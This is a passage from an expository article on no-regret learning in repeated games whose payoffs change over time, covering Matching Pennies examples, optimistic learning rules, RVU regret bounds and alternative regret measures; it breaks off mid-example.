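# Learning in games whose payoffs change over time: regret, convergence and delayed feedback

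## Repeated games, learning rules and changing payoffs

Learning in games concerns players who face each other repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to the results. It draws on game theory, the study of how people with conflicting interests should act, and on online learning, the part of computer science concerned with making decisions one at a time with incomplete information. The subject dates to 1951, when George Brown and Julia Robinson analysed a simple rule for playing the same game repeatedly. For most of the decades since, researchers studied players who adapt to a game whose payoffs stay fixed.

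A time-varying game is a repeated game whose payoffs may change from round to round. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) gives internet routing and online advertising auctions as examples. A learner relies on recent rewards, which may come from payoffs that no longer apply. How much harm this does depends on the learning rule and how the payoffs change.

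### Matching Pennies and equilibrium

In the game of Matching Pennies two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the x-player pays the y-player 1. If they differ, the y-player pays the x-player 1. The payoff matrix A holds the x-player's payments:

| | y-player: heads | y-player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| x-player: heads | 1 | −1 |
| x-player: tails | −1 | 1 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the x-player plays heads with probability 0.6 and the y-player with probability 0.7, so that x = (0.6, 0.4) and y = (0.7, 0.3). The x-player then pays an average of x·A·y = 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.08 per round.

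Both players could do better. Against an opponent who favours heads, the x-player could play tails every time and win 0.4 on average instead of losing 0.08, a gain of 0.48. The y-player could play heads every time and win 0.2, a gain of 0.12. The sum of these gains, 0.60, is the duality gap. It is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone. The only equilibrium in Matching Pennies is for both players to choose heads and tails with probability 0.5. Either action then earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by switching.

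Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single matrix describes both players' payoffs. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel, so each player has its own matrix. For example, two drivers choosing a side of the road might each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise.

Learning works much less well in general-sum games. A learning rule is called uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs, which is the natural condition when players don't know each other's payoffs. According to the survey of earlier work in *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), no uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in all games from all starting points. The positive results listed in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) mostly concern games with special structure. Two-player zero-sum games are the best known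 of these, and most of the theory of changing payoffs starts with them.

### What happens in a round, and what the players see

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, set out the protocol for a game that lasts T rounds. In round t:

1. A matrix A_t, with entries between −1 and 1, comes into force. Neither player knows it.
2. The x-player chooses a mixed strategy x_t and the y-player chooses y_t.
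3. The x-player pays x_t·A_t·y_t and the y-player receives it.
4. Each player sees its reward vector, the payoff that each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's strategy in that round. Neither ever sees the matrix.

With the strategies above and the Matching Pennies matrix, the x-player's reward vector is −A·y = (−0.4, 0.4), so heads would have lost 0.4 and tails would have won 0.4. The y-player's reward vector is (0.2, −0.2).

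A player cannot tell from its reward vector alone whether the game or its opponent's strategy has changed. If every payoff in the matrix changed sign and the y-player swapped its probabilities to (0.3, 0.7), the x-player would see (−0.4, 0.4) again. *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) makes the related point that a player's payoffs change explicitly, through the sequence of games, and implicitly, through what the other players do. Players in that paper need not know that they are in a game. A commuter choosing a route to work, for example, cannot know how many others will choose the same one.

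Under full feedback, a player sees the whole reward vector, while under bandit feedback it learns only the payoff of the action it took. An x-player that lays heads and wins 1 learns nothing about the payoff of tails, because it does not know the matrix. Duvocelle and colleagues have each player estimate the missing information by perturbing its choice at random and inferring from the resulting payoff which direction would have given a higher one. Their convergence results still hold under bandit feedback, but at slower rates. Zhang and colleagues assume full feedback, as does most work on zero-sum games with changing payoffs.

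### Two learning rules

Gradient descent-ascent moves each player a small distance in the direction that would have paid better in the last round. The x-player descends, because it wants to pay less, and the y-player ascends:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η·A_t·y_t

y_{t+1} = y_t + η·A_tᵀ·x_t

Here Aᵀ is the matrix A with its rows and columns exchanged, and the step size η sets how far a player moves in response to one reward vector. If a step leaves the set of probability distributions, the player moves to the nearest point in it. With η = 0.1, the x-player above goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.56, 0.44) and the y-player goes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.72, 0.28). The duality gap falls from 0.60 to 0.56, but the distance of the two strategies from equilibrium rises from 0.316 to 0.322.

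Follow-the-regularized-leader works from the whole history. Each round the player takes the strategy that would have earned most so far, less a penalty that keeps it from betting everything on one action. With u_s for the reward vector of round s and h for the penalty, or regularizer, the player chooses

x_{t+1} = the x that maximises η·x·(u_1 + … + u_t) − h(x).

The choice of h determines the learning rule. If h is half the squared length of x, and x may be any vector, the maximum lies at η·(u_1 + … + u_t). Each round therefore adds η·u_t to x, which is gradient descent-ascent. If h is the sum of x_i·log x_i over the actions, and x must be a probability distribution, the result is multiplicative weights, the best-known rule in the family. The player multiplies the probability of each action by e raised to η times that action's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to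 1.

In the same round, the x-player's weights become 0.6·e^(−0.04) = 0.576 and 0.4·e^(0.04) = 0.416, which rescale to (0.581, 0.419). The y-player's strategy becomes (0.708, 0.292). If a player started at (0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.1, a strategy of (0.6, 0.4) means that the total payoff to heads so far is about 4.05 higher than the total for tails. The latest round reduces that lead by 0.8.

Two refinements matter when payoffs change. Optimistic learning adds a prediction of the next reward vector, normally the last one seen, and extra-gradient takes a trial step in the current round's game before the real step. Both are popular because they correct a defect of the plain rules that appears even in a fixed game.

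### Low regret, good averages, restless play

The usual yardstick for a learning rule is individual regret, a player's total loss minus that of its best single fixed strategy in hindsight. For the x-player it is

Σ x_t·A_t·y_t − min over x of Σ x·A_t·y_t,

with both sums running over the T rounds. Suppose the x-player lays heads in ten rounds of ordinary Matching Pennies while the y-player lays heads seven times and tails three. The x-player pays 7 − 3 = 4. Tails throughout would have won 4, so the regret is 8. A rule has low regret if this quantity grows more slowly than T, so that the shortfall per round shrinks to nothing. Follow-the-regularized-leader with η proportional to 1/√T keeps regret to the order of √T whatever the opponent does. (Stricter measures, such as dynamic regret, allow the comparison strategy to change from round to round.)

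In a fixed zero-sum game, the average strategies of two low-regret players must approach equilibrium, which is called time-average convergence. Let x_t and y_t be the strategies played in round t, x̄ and ȳ their averages over T rounds, and A the payoff matrix. Adding the two regrets cancels the payments actually made, because one player's loss is the other's gain, and leaves the maximum over y of Σ x_t·A·y minus the minimum over x of Σ x·A·y_t. Since A is the same in every round, Σ x_t·A equals T·x̄·A and Σ A·y_t equals T·A·ȳ, so the sum of the regrets is exactly T times the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ). If each player has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, the gap is 200/10,000 = 0.02.

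The proof needs the same matrix in every round. If A_t varies, the total depends on which strategies were played under each matrix, so x̄ and ȳ no longer determine it.

Even in the fixed game, the players' strategies can fail to settle when their averages are good. A version of Matching Pennies in which each player chooses one number shows why. If the players lay heads with probabilities p and q, the expected payment is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If we replace the two factors with x and y, which can be any real numbers, the x-player pays x·y and the equilibrium is (0, 0). Gradient descent-ascent becomes x_{t+1} = x_t − η·y_t and y_{t+1} = y_t + η·x_t. With an exaggerated step size of 1, a start at (1, 0) leads to (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2) and (−4, 0). The players circle the equilibrium and move outwards.

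For any step size η, each round multiplies x² + y² by exactly 1 + η². Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, attribute this outward drift to the accumulated error of moving in discrete steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop the rotation. With η = 0.01 and a start at distance 1, the players go round the equilibrium about sixteen times in 10,000 rounds and finish at distance 1.65. Their averages are still close to zero. By the update for y, the x-values sum to the total change in y divided by η, so the average of x is that change divided by η·T = 100. The change is at most 2.65 in size, so the average is within 0.03 of zero.

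Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version of this for follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time, where steps are infinitely small and the outward drift vanishes. In any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different regularizers. In discrete time, multiplicative weights fails to converge in such games and can move toward the edge of the strategy space, where a player almost never uses some action.

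In general-sum games, low regret guarantees less about averages. It ensures only that the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. That set can contain many distributions that are not Nash equilibria. Lloyd Shapley gave an early example of learning that cycles in a general-sum game, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) covers cases in which the time average does not reach equilibrium either.

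### How payoffs change

In some games, the payoff matrix converges to a fixed matrix A, so that A_t = A + B_t with a disturbance B_t that shrinks to zero. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, motivated by outside noise that vanishes over time. Anagnostides and colleagues mention a case where the disturbance is deliberate, in which a mediator pays players to steer them towards a desirable equilibrium and gradually phases out the payments.

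Payoffs can also repeat, with A_t returning to the same matrix after a fixed number of rounds. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of service providers competing for users in a market whose size changes with the seasons. The stakes rise and fall while the equilibrium may stay the same. Biology has clearer examples. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* studies the Hawk-Dove game, a contest between aggressive and peaceful animals, under daily or seasonal changes in temperature or nutrients. *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* uses the example of bacterial populations in which experimenters switch an antibiotic on and off. The drug slows the growth of normal cells, and resistant "persister" cells sustain the population until the drug is withdrawn.

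Drifting payoffs neither settle nor repeat. Internet routing and advertising auctions fit this case most naturally, since traffic and bidders keep changing. The set of bidders can also vary. Duvocelle and colleagues model an absent player by setting its payoff to zero and making everyone else's payoff independent of its action, so a game with arrivals and departures becomes an ordinary time-varying game with a fixed list of players.

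Zhang and colleagues consider a harsher setting, in which an adversary knows both players' algorithms and all their past choices and uses this knowledge to pick each payoff matrix. This worst case does not model any particular market or ecosystem, but a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds for every other kind of change. Some goals, however, cannot be achieved against it.

Finally, payoffs may respond to play. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from biology and machine learning, including training schemes that raise the difficulty where the learner did worst. In one of the biological models, cooperators improve a shared environment and defectors degrade it. If y is the share of cooperators and θ is the ratio of the rate of improvement to the rate of damage, the environment improves whenever θ·y exceeds 1 − y. With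 θ = 2, it improves when more than a third of the population cooperates. The state of the environment in turn sets the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. For a broad class of such systems, Skoulakis and colleagues proved that the environment can be treated as an extra player, which turns the changing game into a fixed one with more players. The result doesn't cover payoffs that follow the seasons, because the environment in these systems changes only in response to the players.

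### The sign-flipping game

The simplest periodic example is Matching Pennies with all payoffs multiplied by −1 in even rounds. The matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in odd rounds, when the y-player wants the coins to match, and rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in even rounds, when the x-player does.

Every payoff switches between −1 and 1 each round, which is the largest change possible when payoffs are confined to that range. If the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, the expected payment is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) in odd rounds and the negative of that in even rounds. A player who chooses heads and tails with equal probability makes the expected payment zero whatever the opponent does, and uniform play by both players is the only equilibrium in every round. Averaging the matrices would lose this information, because the average over any two consecutive rounds is the zero matrix, for which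 every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

*Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a close variant of the sign-flipping game, alternating between the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and its negative. Each of these matrices is half a Matching Pennies matrix plus a constant. The constant adds the same amount to the reward of both actions, so it cancels when multiplicative weights rescales its weights into probabilities. Under this rule, the game is therefore equivalent to the sign-flipping game with payoffs half as large, starting from the opposite sign.

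The one-number form also works here. The x-player chooses any real number x, the y-player chooses any real number y, and the x-player pays x·a_t·y, with a_t = +1 in odd rounds and −1 in even ones. The equilibrium is (0, 0) in every round. Because x and y have no limits, each update is linear and the path of play can be computed exactly, but the strategies can grow without bound.

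## The gap between the last feedback and the next reward

A player chooses its strategy for each round using the rewards it saw in earlier rounds. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that in time-varying games "a gap between the true reward and feedback always exists". A short calculation gives the size of this gap and shows that "always" is slightly too strong.

### Where the gap comes from

In round t the x-player's actions would cost it A_t·y_t, with one entry for each action. (Its reward vector is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The last such vector it has seen is A_{t−1}·y_{t−1}. Subtracting the old vector from the new one, and adding and subtracting A_{t−1}·y_t along the way, gives

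A_t·y_t − A_{t−1}·y_{t−1} = (A_t − A_{t−1})·y_t + A_{t−1}·(y_t − y_{t−1}).

The left side is the x-player's feedback gap, up to sign. On the right, the payoff part (A_t − A_{t−1})·y_t comes from the change in the game, and the opponent part A_{t−1}·(y_t − y_{t−1}) comes from the other player's learning. The y-player's gap splits the same way, with A_tᵀ in place of A_t and x_t in place of y_t.

Suppose the y-player in Matching Pennies moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.72, 0.28) while all payoffs grow by 10%. The x-player last saw losses of (0.4, −0.4) and now faces 1.1 × (0.44, −0.44) = (0.484, −0.484). The gap is (0.084, −0.084), of which (0.044, −0.044) comes from the change in payoffs and (0.04, −0.04) from the opponent's move. Splitting the gap with A_t·y_{t−1} instead would make the payoff part (0.04, −0.04) and the opponent part (0.044, −0.044), so the exact division is a convention. With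 either split, the payoff part is zero if the payoffs stay fixed, and the opponent part is zero if the y-player does not move.

Only the opponent part depends on how the players learn. It is at most the largest payoff times the distance that the opponent moved, and that distance shrinks with the step size. No step size has any effect on the change in the matrix. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the payoff part can be as large as 2 for each action in every round, however cautiously everyone plays. (Delayed feedback widens the gap further, because the latest vector a player has seen then comes from an older round.)

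### Testing "always"

A gap can exist even in a fixed game. The payoff part is then zero, but the opponent part remains as long as the opponent keeps moving. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, describe learning as inherently nonstationary even when the game never changes.

A time-varying game does not guarantee a gap either. If the y-player in the sign-flipping game plays uniformly, the x-player's feedback is (0, 0) in every round and always matches the next round's reward. The two parts of the gap can also cancel. In the earlier example where the payoffs change sign and the y-player swaps (0.7, 0.3) for (0.3, 0.7), the payoff part is (0.8, −0.8) and the opponent part is (−0.8, 0.8). Fujimoto and colleagues' remark is best read as describing what usually happens.

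If A_t = A + B_t and B_t shrinks to zero, the part of the gap caused by changing payoffs, (B_t − B_{t−1})·y_t, also shrinks to zero. If the entries of B_t have size 1/t, this part is at most about 0.002 per action by round 1,000. Nearly all of the remaining gap then comes from changes in the opponent's strategy.

A large gap can be harmless, because only the part that differs between actions can mislead a player. Suppose that the payoffs are half those of Matching Pennies, with 0.5 added to every entry in odd rounds and subtracted in even ones. The rewards of heads and tails then rise or fall together by 1 every round. This shift doesn't affect the choices of follow-the-regularized-leader over probability distributions, just as the constant in the variant of the sign-flipping game doesn't affect those of multiplicative weights. It doesn't affect regret either, since the player's loss and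 the loss of the best fixed strategy shift by the same amount.

A learning rule can still react to a harmless gap if it measures the gap's raw size. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, use a step size that shrinks as squared changes in the feedback accumulate. With two actions, it starts at 0.71 and falls to 0.14 after a hundred changes of size 1, even if each change is the same for both actions. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) proves a regret bound for fixed games that avoids one form of this sensitivity. The bound is proportional to the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. Adding 100 to every payoff of Matching Pennies leaves that difference at 2, although the largest payoff rises from 1 to 101.

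The sign-flipping game is the opposite extreme. If the y-player stays at (0.7, 0.3), the x-player's reward vector is (−0.4, 0.4) in odd rounds and (0.4, −0.4) in even ones. The last feedback is always the negative of the next reward vector, so the gap between them is twice as large as the reward vector. From round 2 on, an x-player that always took the previous round's best action would lose 0.4 per round, while one that took the other action would win 0.4. The feedback is all the x-player needs to choose the better action, provided it knows the payoffs are about to flip.

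### Why the gap is neither noise nor corruption

In each of these examples, the feedback accurately describes its own round and misleads only players who assume it also describes the next one.

Averaging over rounds reduces noise but doesn't close a feedback gap. In the usual noise model, a player observes its true reward vector plus a random error with mean zero. If the error is typically about 0.5 in size, the average over 100 independent rounds is off by about 0.05, so with enough rounds a player can estimate the true average accurately. But in the sign-flipping game, the true reward vectors over two rounds, (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.4), average to (0, 0), which differs from the reward vector in both rounds.

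Errors caused by corruption may not average out. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* considers two kinds of corruption. Players may depart from their algorithm's strategies, and the rewards they observe may differ from the actual rewards for the strategies played. A budget limits the total of each kind over all rounds. In two-player zero-sum games, a player's regret bound grows with the square root of the opponent's departures from its algorithm but linearly with the player's own, so each player has a reason to follow its algorithm.

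Results on corrupted feedback can also apply to games whose payoffs change over time. If interference distorts the feedback on its way to the player, the player still earns the undistorted reward. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* also considers players who earn the altered reward, and recommends this version when the payoff matrix changes over time. A time-varying game then counts as a fixed game plus corruption. If Matching Pennies flips its signs in 100 rounds out of 10,000, the altered rewards differ from the normal ones by at most 200 in total, and the regret bound is of order √200 ≈ 14, compared with √10,000 = 100 for an arbitrary sequence of payoffs.

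This works because there is a normal game to compare with. In the sign-flipping game, neither matrix is more normal than the other. If we measure corruption from their average, the zero matrix, the total can be as large as T, and the bound returns to the order of √T.

### Optimism as a bet

Optimistic learning responds to the gap by guessing the next reward vector. The optimistic version of follow-the-regularized-leader adds its guess, normally the last vector seen, to the total of past rewards:

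x_{t+1} = the x that maximises η·x·(u_1 + … + u_t + u_t) − h(x).

The latest round's vector therefore counts twice. In the next round it counts once and the new vector counts twice, so the gradient form of the rule moves each player by η·(2u_t − u_{t−1}). With the penalty that produces multiplicative weights, the rule is called Optimistic Hedge. In *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a method for finding equilibria that Leonid Popov published in 1980, and credit Rakhlin and Sridharan with bringing it into online learning in 2013.

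In the earlier example with η = 0.1, an x-player at (0.6, 0.4) had a lead of about 4.05 for heads in its total payoffs, and the latest round cut the lead to 3.25. Plain multiplicative weights then plays heads with probability 0.581. Optimistic Hedge predicts that the next round will repeat the last, so it subtracts another 0.8 from the lead, leaving 2.45, and plays heads with probability 0.561. Suppose that the y-player stays at (0.7, 0.3). If the payoffs stay the same, the optimistic player loses 0.049 in the next round instead of 0.064. If they flip, it wins 0.049 instead of 0.064. The prediction therefore changes the player's payoff by about 0.016 in either case.

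How often such a bet pays depends on how fast the rewards vary. Dagan and colleagues consider a small oscillation in a player's losses that advances by an angle ω each round, so that a full cycle takes 2π/ω rounds. To a first approximation, the oscillation changes the growth of regret per round in proportion to

1/2 − cos ω.

The formula compares the squared gap with the squared prediction. For an oscillation of average squared size 1, the squared one-round change averages 2 − 2·cos ω, and half of that minus half of 1 gives the expression above. This factor is close to −1/2 for slow oscillations, where ω is near zero, so they lower regret. It reaches zero at a cycle of six rounds, and faster oscillations raise regret. It is 1/2 at a cycle of four rounds and 3/2, the worst possible value, for losses that flip every round.

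Optimistic players in a fixed game can keep the odds on their side, because slow learning by everyone produces slowly changing rewards.

### How movement pays for prediction errors in a fixed game

Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, turned this observation into a proof. They showed that optimistic rules satisfy an inequality called "regret bounded by variation in utilities", or RVU. For a player with strategies x_t and reward vectors u_t it reads

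regret ≤ α + β·Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖² − γ·Σ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the ordinary length of a vector v. For optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader, α is the range of the penalty h divided by η, β is η and γ is 1/(4η).

The argument works because the last sum has a minus sign in front of it. A player that could see each reward vector before choosing its strategy would have regret of at most α, and lower still the more it moved, since each move would take it towards rewards that it knew were coming. An optimistic player has to predict the vector instead, and the term β·Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖² accounts for its prediction errors. When the prediction is the last vector, the error is exactly the feedback gap.

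Consider a fixed zero-sum game with two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. Let h be half the squared length of a player's strategy. With two actions, h ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, so α = 1/(4η). Let S_x and S_y be the total squared movement of each player's strategy.

1. Because A is fixed, the x-player's rewards change only when the y-player moves: u_t − u_{t−1} = −A·(y_t − y_{t−1}).
2. A two-by-two matrix with entries between −1 and 1 can at most double the length of a vector, so the x-player's squared prediction errors add up to at most 4·S_y. Likewise, the y-player's add up to at most 4·S_x.
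3. Adding the two RVU inequalities gives a total regret of at most 2α + 4η·(S_x + S_y) − (S_x + S_y)/(4η).
4. If η is at most 1/4, the movement terms outweigh the prediction errors and both can go.

With η = 1/4, the remainder is 2α = 2. The first round adds at most 1 more, because there is no earlier feedback to predict from. The two players' total regret is therefore at most 3 after any number of rounds. Since total regret divided by T is the duality gap of the average strategies, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0003. The gap was 0.02 in the earlier example of a plain rule, where each player had a regret of 100.

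In a fixed zero-sum game, a bound on the players' total regret also limits each player's regret. The total is T times a duality gap, so it can't be negative. With η = 1/8, some of the movement terms are left over, and the total is at most 4.5 − 1.5·(S_x + S_y). Since the total is at least zero, S_x + S_y is at most 3. Each player's RVU inequality then limits its regret to 3.75.

### Constant regret for every player

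In general-sum games the last step fails because the total regret can be negative. If one player's regret is −50 and another's is 52, the total is only 2, so a bound on the total does not bound each player's regret. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives this as the reason the RVU argument alone cannot keep every player's regret constant.

Without the cancellation, the argument still gives an individual regret of order T^(1/4). Strategies move by an amount of order η per round, so the squared prediction errors add up to order η²·T, and the RVU bound multiplies this sum by η. Balancing the resulting η³·T against the 1/η in α gives η = T^(−1/4), and hence the T^(1/4) regret. At T = 10,000, T^(1/4) is 10 and √T is 100. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich improved the bound to a power of log T in 2021. Whether a bound could be independent of T remained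 open until August 2026, when Liu and colleagues proved one for every finite game.

Liu and colleagues improve the prediction by extrapolating from recent changes in a player's rewards instead of repeating the last vector. With n players, they extrapolate n times. Without smoothing, this can multiply an oscillation by 2ⁿ, or 1,024 with ten players. They therefore pass the rewards through a chain of moving averages, which limits the factor to about 1.7 for ten players. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently reaches a constant regret bound, with a prediction that also becomes more elaborate as the number of players grows.

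Soleymani and Piliouras then showed that the last reward vector is enough. Their rule multiplies each action's weight by the prediction, whereas earlier methods added the prediction to the running total. Each player's regret is at most 96·√n·(2 + log k) with n players and k actions each. For two players with two actions that is about 366, which √T exceeds after roughly 134,000 rounds. An optional safeguard lowers the step size when necessary and keeps regret of order √T against arbitrary opponents. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, obtain a bound of the same order with Optimistic Hedge itself. Each player reduces its step size when its regret becomes very negative, so that one player's negative regret does not offset another's positive regret. The constant is larger, giving a bound of about 5,000 for two players with two actions.

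| Work | What the prediction uses | Order of each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | last reward vector | √n·log k·T^(1/4) |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | last reward vector | n·log k·(log T)⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues | n moving averages | n²¹·(log k)⁴ |
| Abbadi and colleagues | longer history, discounted | n³·(log k)² |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | last reward vector | √n·log k |
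| Ha and Luo | last reward vector, adaptive step | √n·log k |

All of these bounds concern individual regret. The last four do not depend on T, and under them the average joint play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of 1/T. *Constant swap regret in general-sum games via two-scale higher-order optimism* (Tung Mai, 2026) covers swap regret, which is stricter. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) lists swap regret among the new bounds independent of T. Swap regret compares a player's payoff with what it would have received by replacing each of its actions with another according to a fixed rule. Low swap regret leads to correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from its recommended action.

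The adaptive step in Ha and Luo's method matters. Dagan and colleagues proved that Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size has constant regret of order k·log k when two players use it. With three or more players, its regret grows exponentially with the number of actions in some games. In the two-player case, one player's rewards change only if the other moves, and the other moves only if its own rewards vary, so the movement terms can offset the prediction errors. The three-player construction breaks this loop. Two players repeat a cycle every four rounds, and a third observes them and predicts badly at that frequency, where 1/2 − cos ω equals 1/2. Small steps produce only slow oscillations, so the construction speeds them up in stages, each with eight actions and twice the frequency of the stage before. Ten doublings shorten a cycle from 4,096 rounds to four.

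The third player is in a similar position to a learner in a time-varying game, because its rewards change quickly and its own caution does not prevent this. Here the oscillation comes from slow learners in a fixed game, whereas a changing payoff matrix can produce it directly.

### The same argument with changing payoffs

Step 1 of the RVU argument is the one that fails when the matrix changes. The x-player's prediction error now has both parts of the gap:

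u_t − u_{t−1} = −(A_t − A_{t−1})·y_t − A_{t−1}·(y_t − y_{t−1}).

Let Δ_t be the largest change in any entry of the matrix between rounds t−1 and t. With two actions, the payoff part has a squared length of at most 2·Δ_t². The opponent part has a squared length of at most 4·‖y_t − y_{t−1}‖², as before. The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, so the squared gap is at most 4·Δ_t² + 8·‖y_t − y_{t−1}‖². The same holds for the y-player. Adding the RVU inequalities gives a total regret of at most

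2α + 8η·V_T + 8η·(S_x + S_y) − (S_x + S_y)/(4η),

where V_T = ΣΔ_t² is the payoff variation. For η up to about 0.177 the movement terms still cover the opponents' part of the errors. Nothing covers 8η·V_T, because no player's movement caused it. Apart from a small constant for the first round, the total regret is at most

1/(2η) + 8η·V_T.

A smaller step size η reduces the term from changing payoffs but increases the 1/(2η) term. If V_T is at least 2 and the players know it in advance, the best choice is η = 1/(4√V_T), which gives a bound of 4√V_T.

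Because V_T adds up squares, small changes add little to it. Ten thousand changes of 0.01 give V_T = 1, the same as a single change of 1. V_T can stay bounded if the payoffs settle. If every entry of B_t has size 1/t and changes sign each round, V_T never exceeds 4.3 and total regret stays bounded. If the size is 1/√t instead, V_T is about 37 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing like 4·log T. In the sign-flipping game, Δ_t is 2 every round, so V_T = 4·(T − 1) and the bound for optimism is about 8√T, which is no better in order than the guarantee for a plain rule.

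V_T can also overstate the harm that payoff changes do, so the leftover term is an upper limit on that harm. Adding a constant to every payoff in one round and subtracting it in the next makes V_T grow in proportion to T without affecting play, and uniform play leaves no gap in the sign-flipping game.

The step from total to individual regret also has to change, because total regret in a zero-sum game cannot be negative while the matrix is fixed but can be when it varies. Suppose that in round 1 the x-player loses 0 on the top row and 1 on the bottom row, whatever the y-player does, and that these losses swap in round 2. An x-player that picks the row with zero loss each time loses 0 overall, while either fixed row would have lost 1. Its regret is −1 and the y-player's is 0, so the total is −1. Zhang and colleagues extend RVU to dynamic regret, where the comparison strategy may change between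 rounds. Their bound on individual regret contains V_T and a measure of how far the equilibrium moves or how widely the payoffs spread.

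## What regret measures when the game changes

Most of the bounds so far are on individual regret, which compares a player with its best fixed strategy. If the payoffs change, there may be no good fixed strategy to compare with, so researchers have proposed other measures. The same play can score zero on one of these and the worst possible total on another.

### Five yardsticks

Every zero-sum game has a value, the expected payment when both players use equilibrium strategies, which is 0 for Matching Pennies. Let v_t be the value of the game in round t. All sums below run over T rounds, and the first two rows show the x-player's regret. The y-player's regret has the same form with the signs reversed.

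| Yardstick | Formula | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Individual regret | Σ x_t·A_t·y_t − min over x of Σ x·A_t·y_t | best fixed strategy |
| Dynamic regret | Σ x_t·A_t·y_t − Σ u_t·A_t·y_t | any sequence of strategies u_1, …, u_T |
| Nash-equilibrium regret | size of (Σ x_t·A_t·y_t − value of A_1 + … + A_T) | value of the summed game |
| Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret | size of (Σ x_t·A_t·y_t − Σ v_t) | sum of the values of the rounds |
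| Cumulative duality gap | Σ (max over y of x_t·A_t·y − min over x of x·A_t·y_t) | best responses in each round |

*Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs* (Rivera Cardoso, Abernethy and colleagues, 2019) introduced Nash-equilibrium regret. Zhang and colleagues criticised it and proposed a dynamic version, which they use with individual regret and the cumulative duality gap. The similar term "Nash regret" in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead means one player's shortfall against the value of a fixed game.

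Dynamic regret depends on the comparison strategies u_t. If u_t is the best fixed strategy in every round, dynamic regret equals individual regret. If u_t is the best response to y_t in each round, dynamic regret is as large as it can be. When both players are compared with their best responses, their dynamic regrets add up to the cumulative duality gap, because their actual payoffs cancel as before.

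Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, warn against always comparing a learner with the best response in each round. If each round's losses are random draws from the same distribution, which action is best in any one round depends partly on chance, and a learner that tries to match it is fitting noise. They prefer guarantees that hold for every comparison sequence at once.

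The cumulative duality gap is never smaller than either player's individual regret or the dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret. To prove this for the Nash-equilibrium regret, Zhang and colleagues consider what the x-player would pay in each round if it best-responded to the y-player's strategy, and what the y-player would receive if it best-responded to the x-player's. The difference between these two amounts is that round's duality gap. The actual payment and the game's value v_t both lie between them, so they differ by at most the duality gap.

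A sixth measure, tracking error, adds up the distances between the players' strategies and the equilibrium of each round. It can be large even when the payoffs are tiny. Dividing every payoff in Matching Pennies by 100 leaves two players who both play heads just as far from equilibrium, but reduces their duality gap from 2 to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues left tracking error aside because the best guarantees known to them, even for a fixed game, depended on a constant that can be arbitrarily large.

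### Perfect play with a regret of T/2

Zhang and colleagues' main objection to Nash-equilibrium regret is a game with two phases. The players play ordinary Matching Pennies for the first T/2 rounds, then switch to this matrix:

| | y-player: heads | y-player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| x-player: heads | 1 | −1 |
| x-player: tails | 1 | −1 |

In the second phase the x-player's choice makes no difference, and the y-player wins 1 per round by laying heads.

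Suppose both players use equilibrium strategies in every round. They play uniformly in the first phase, so the average payment is 0. In the second phase the x-player pays 1 per round, so the total payment is T/2.

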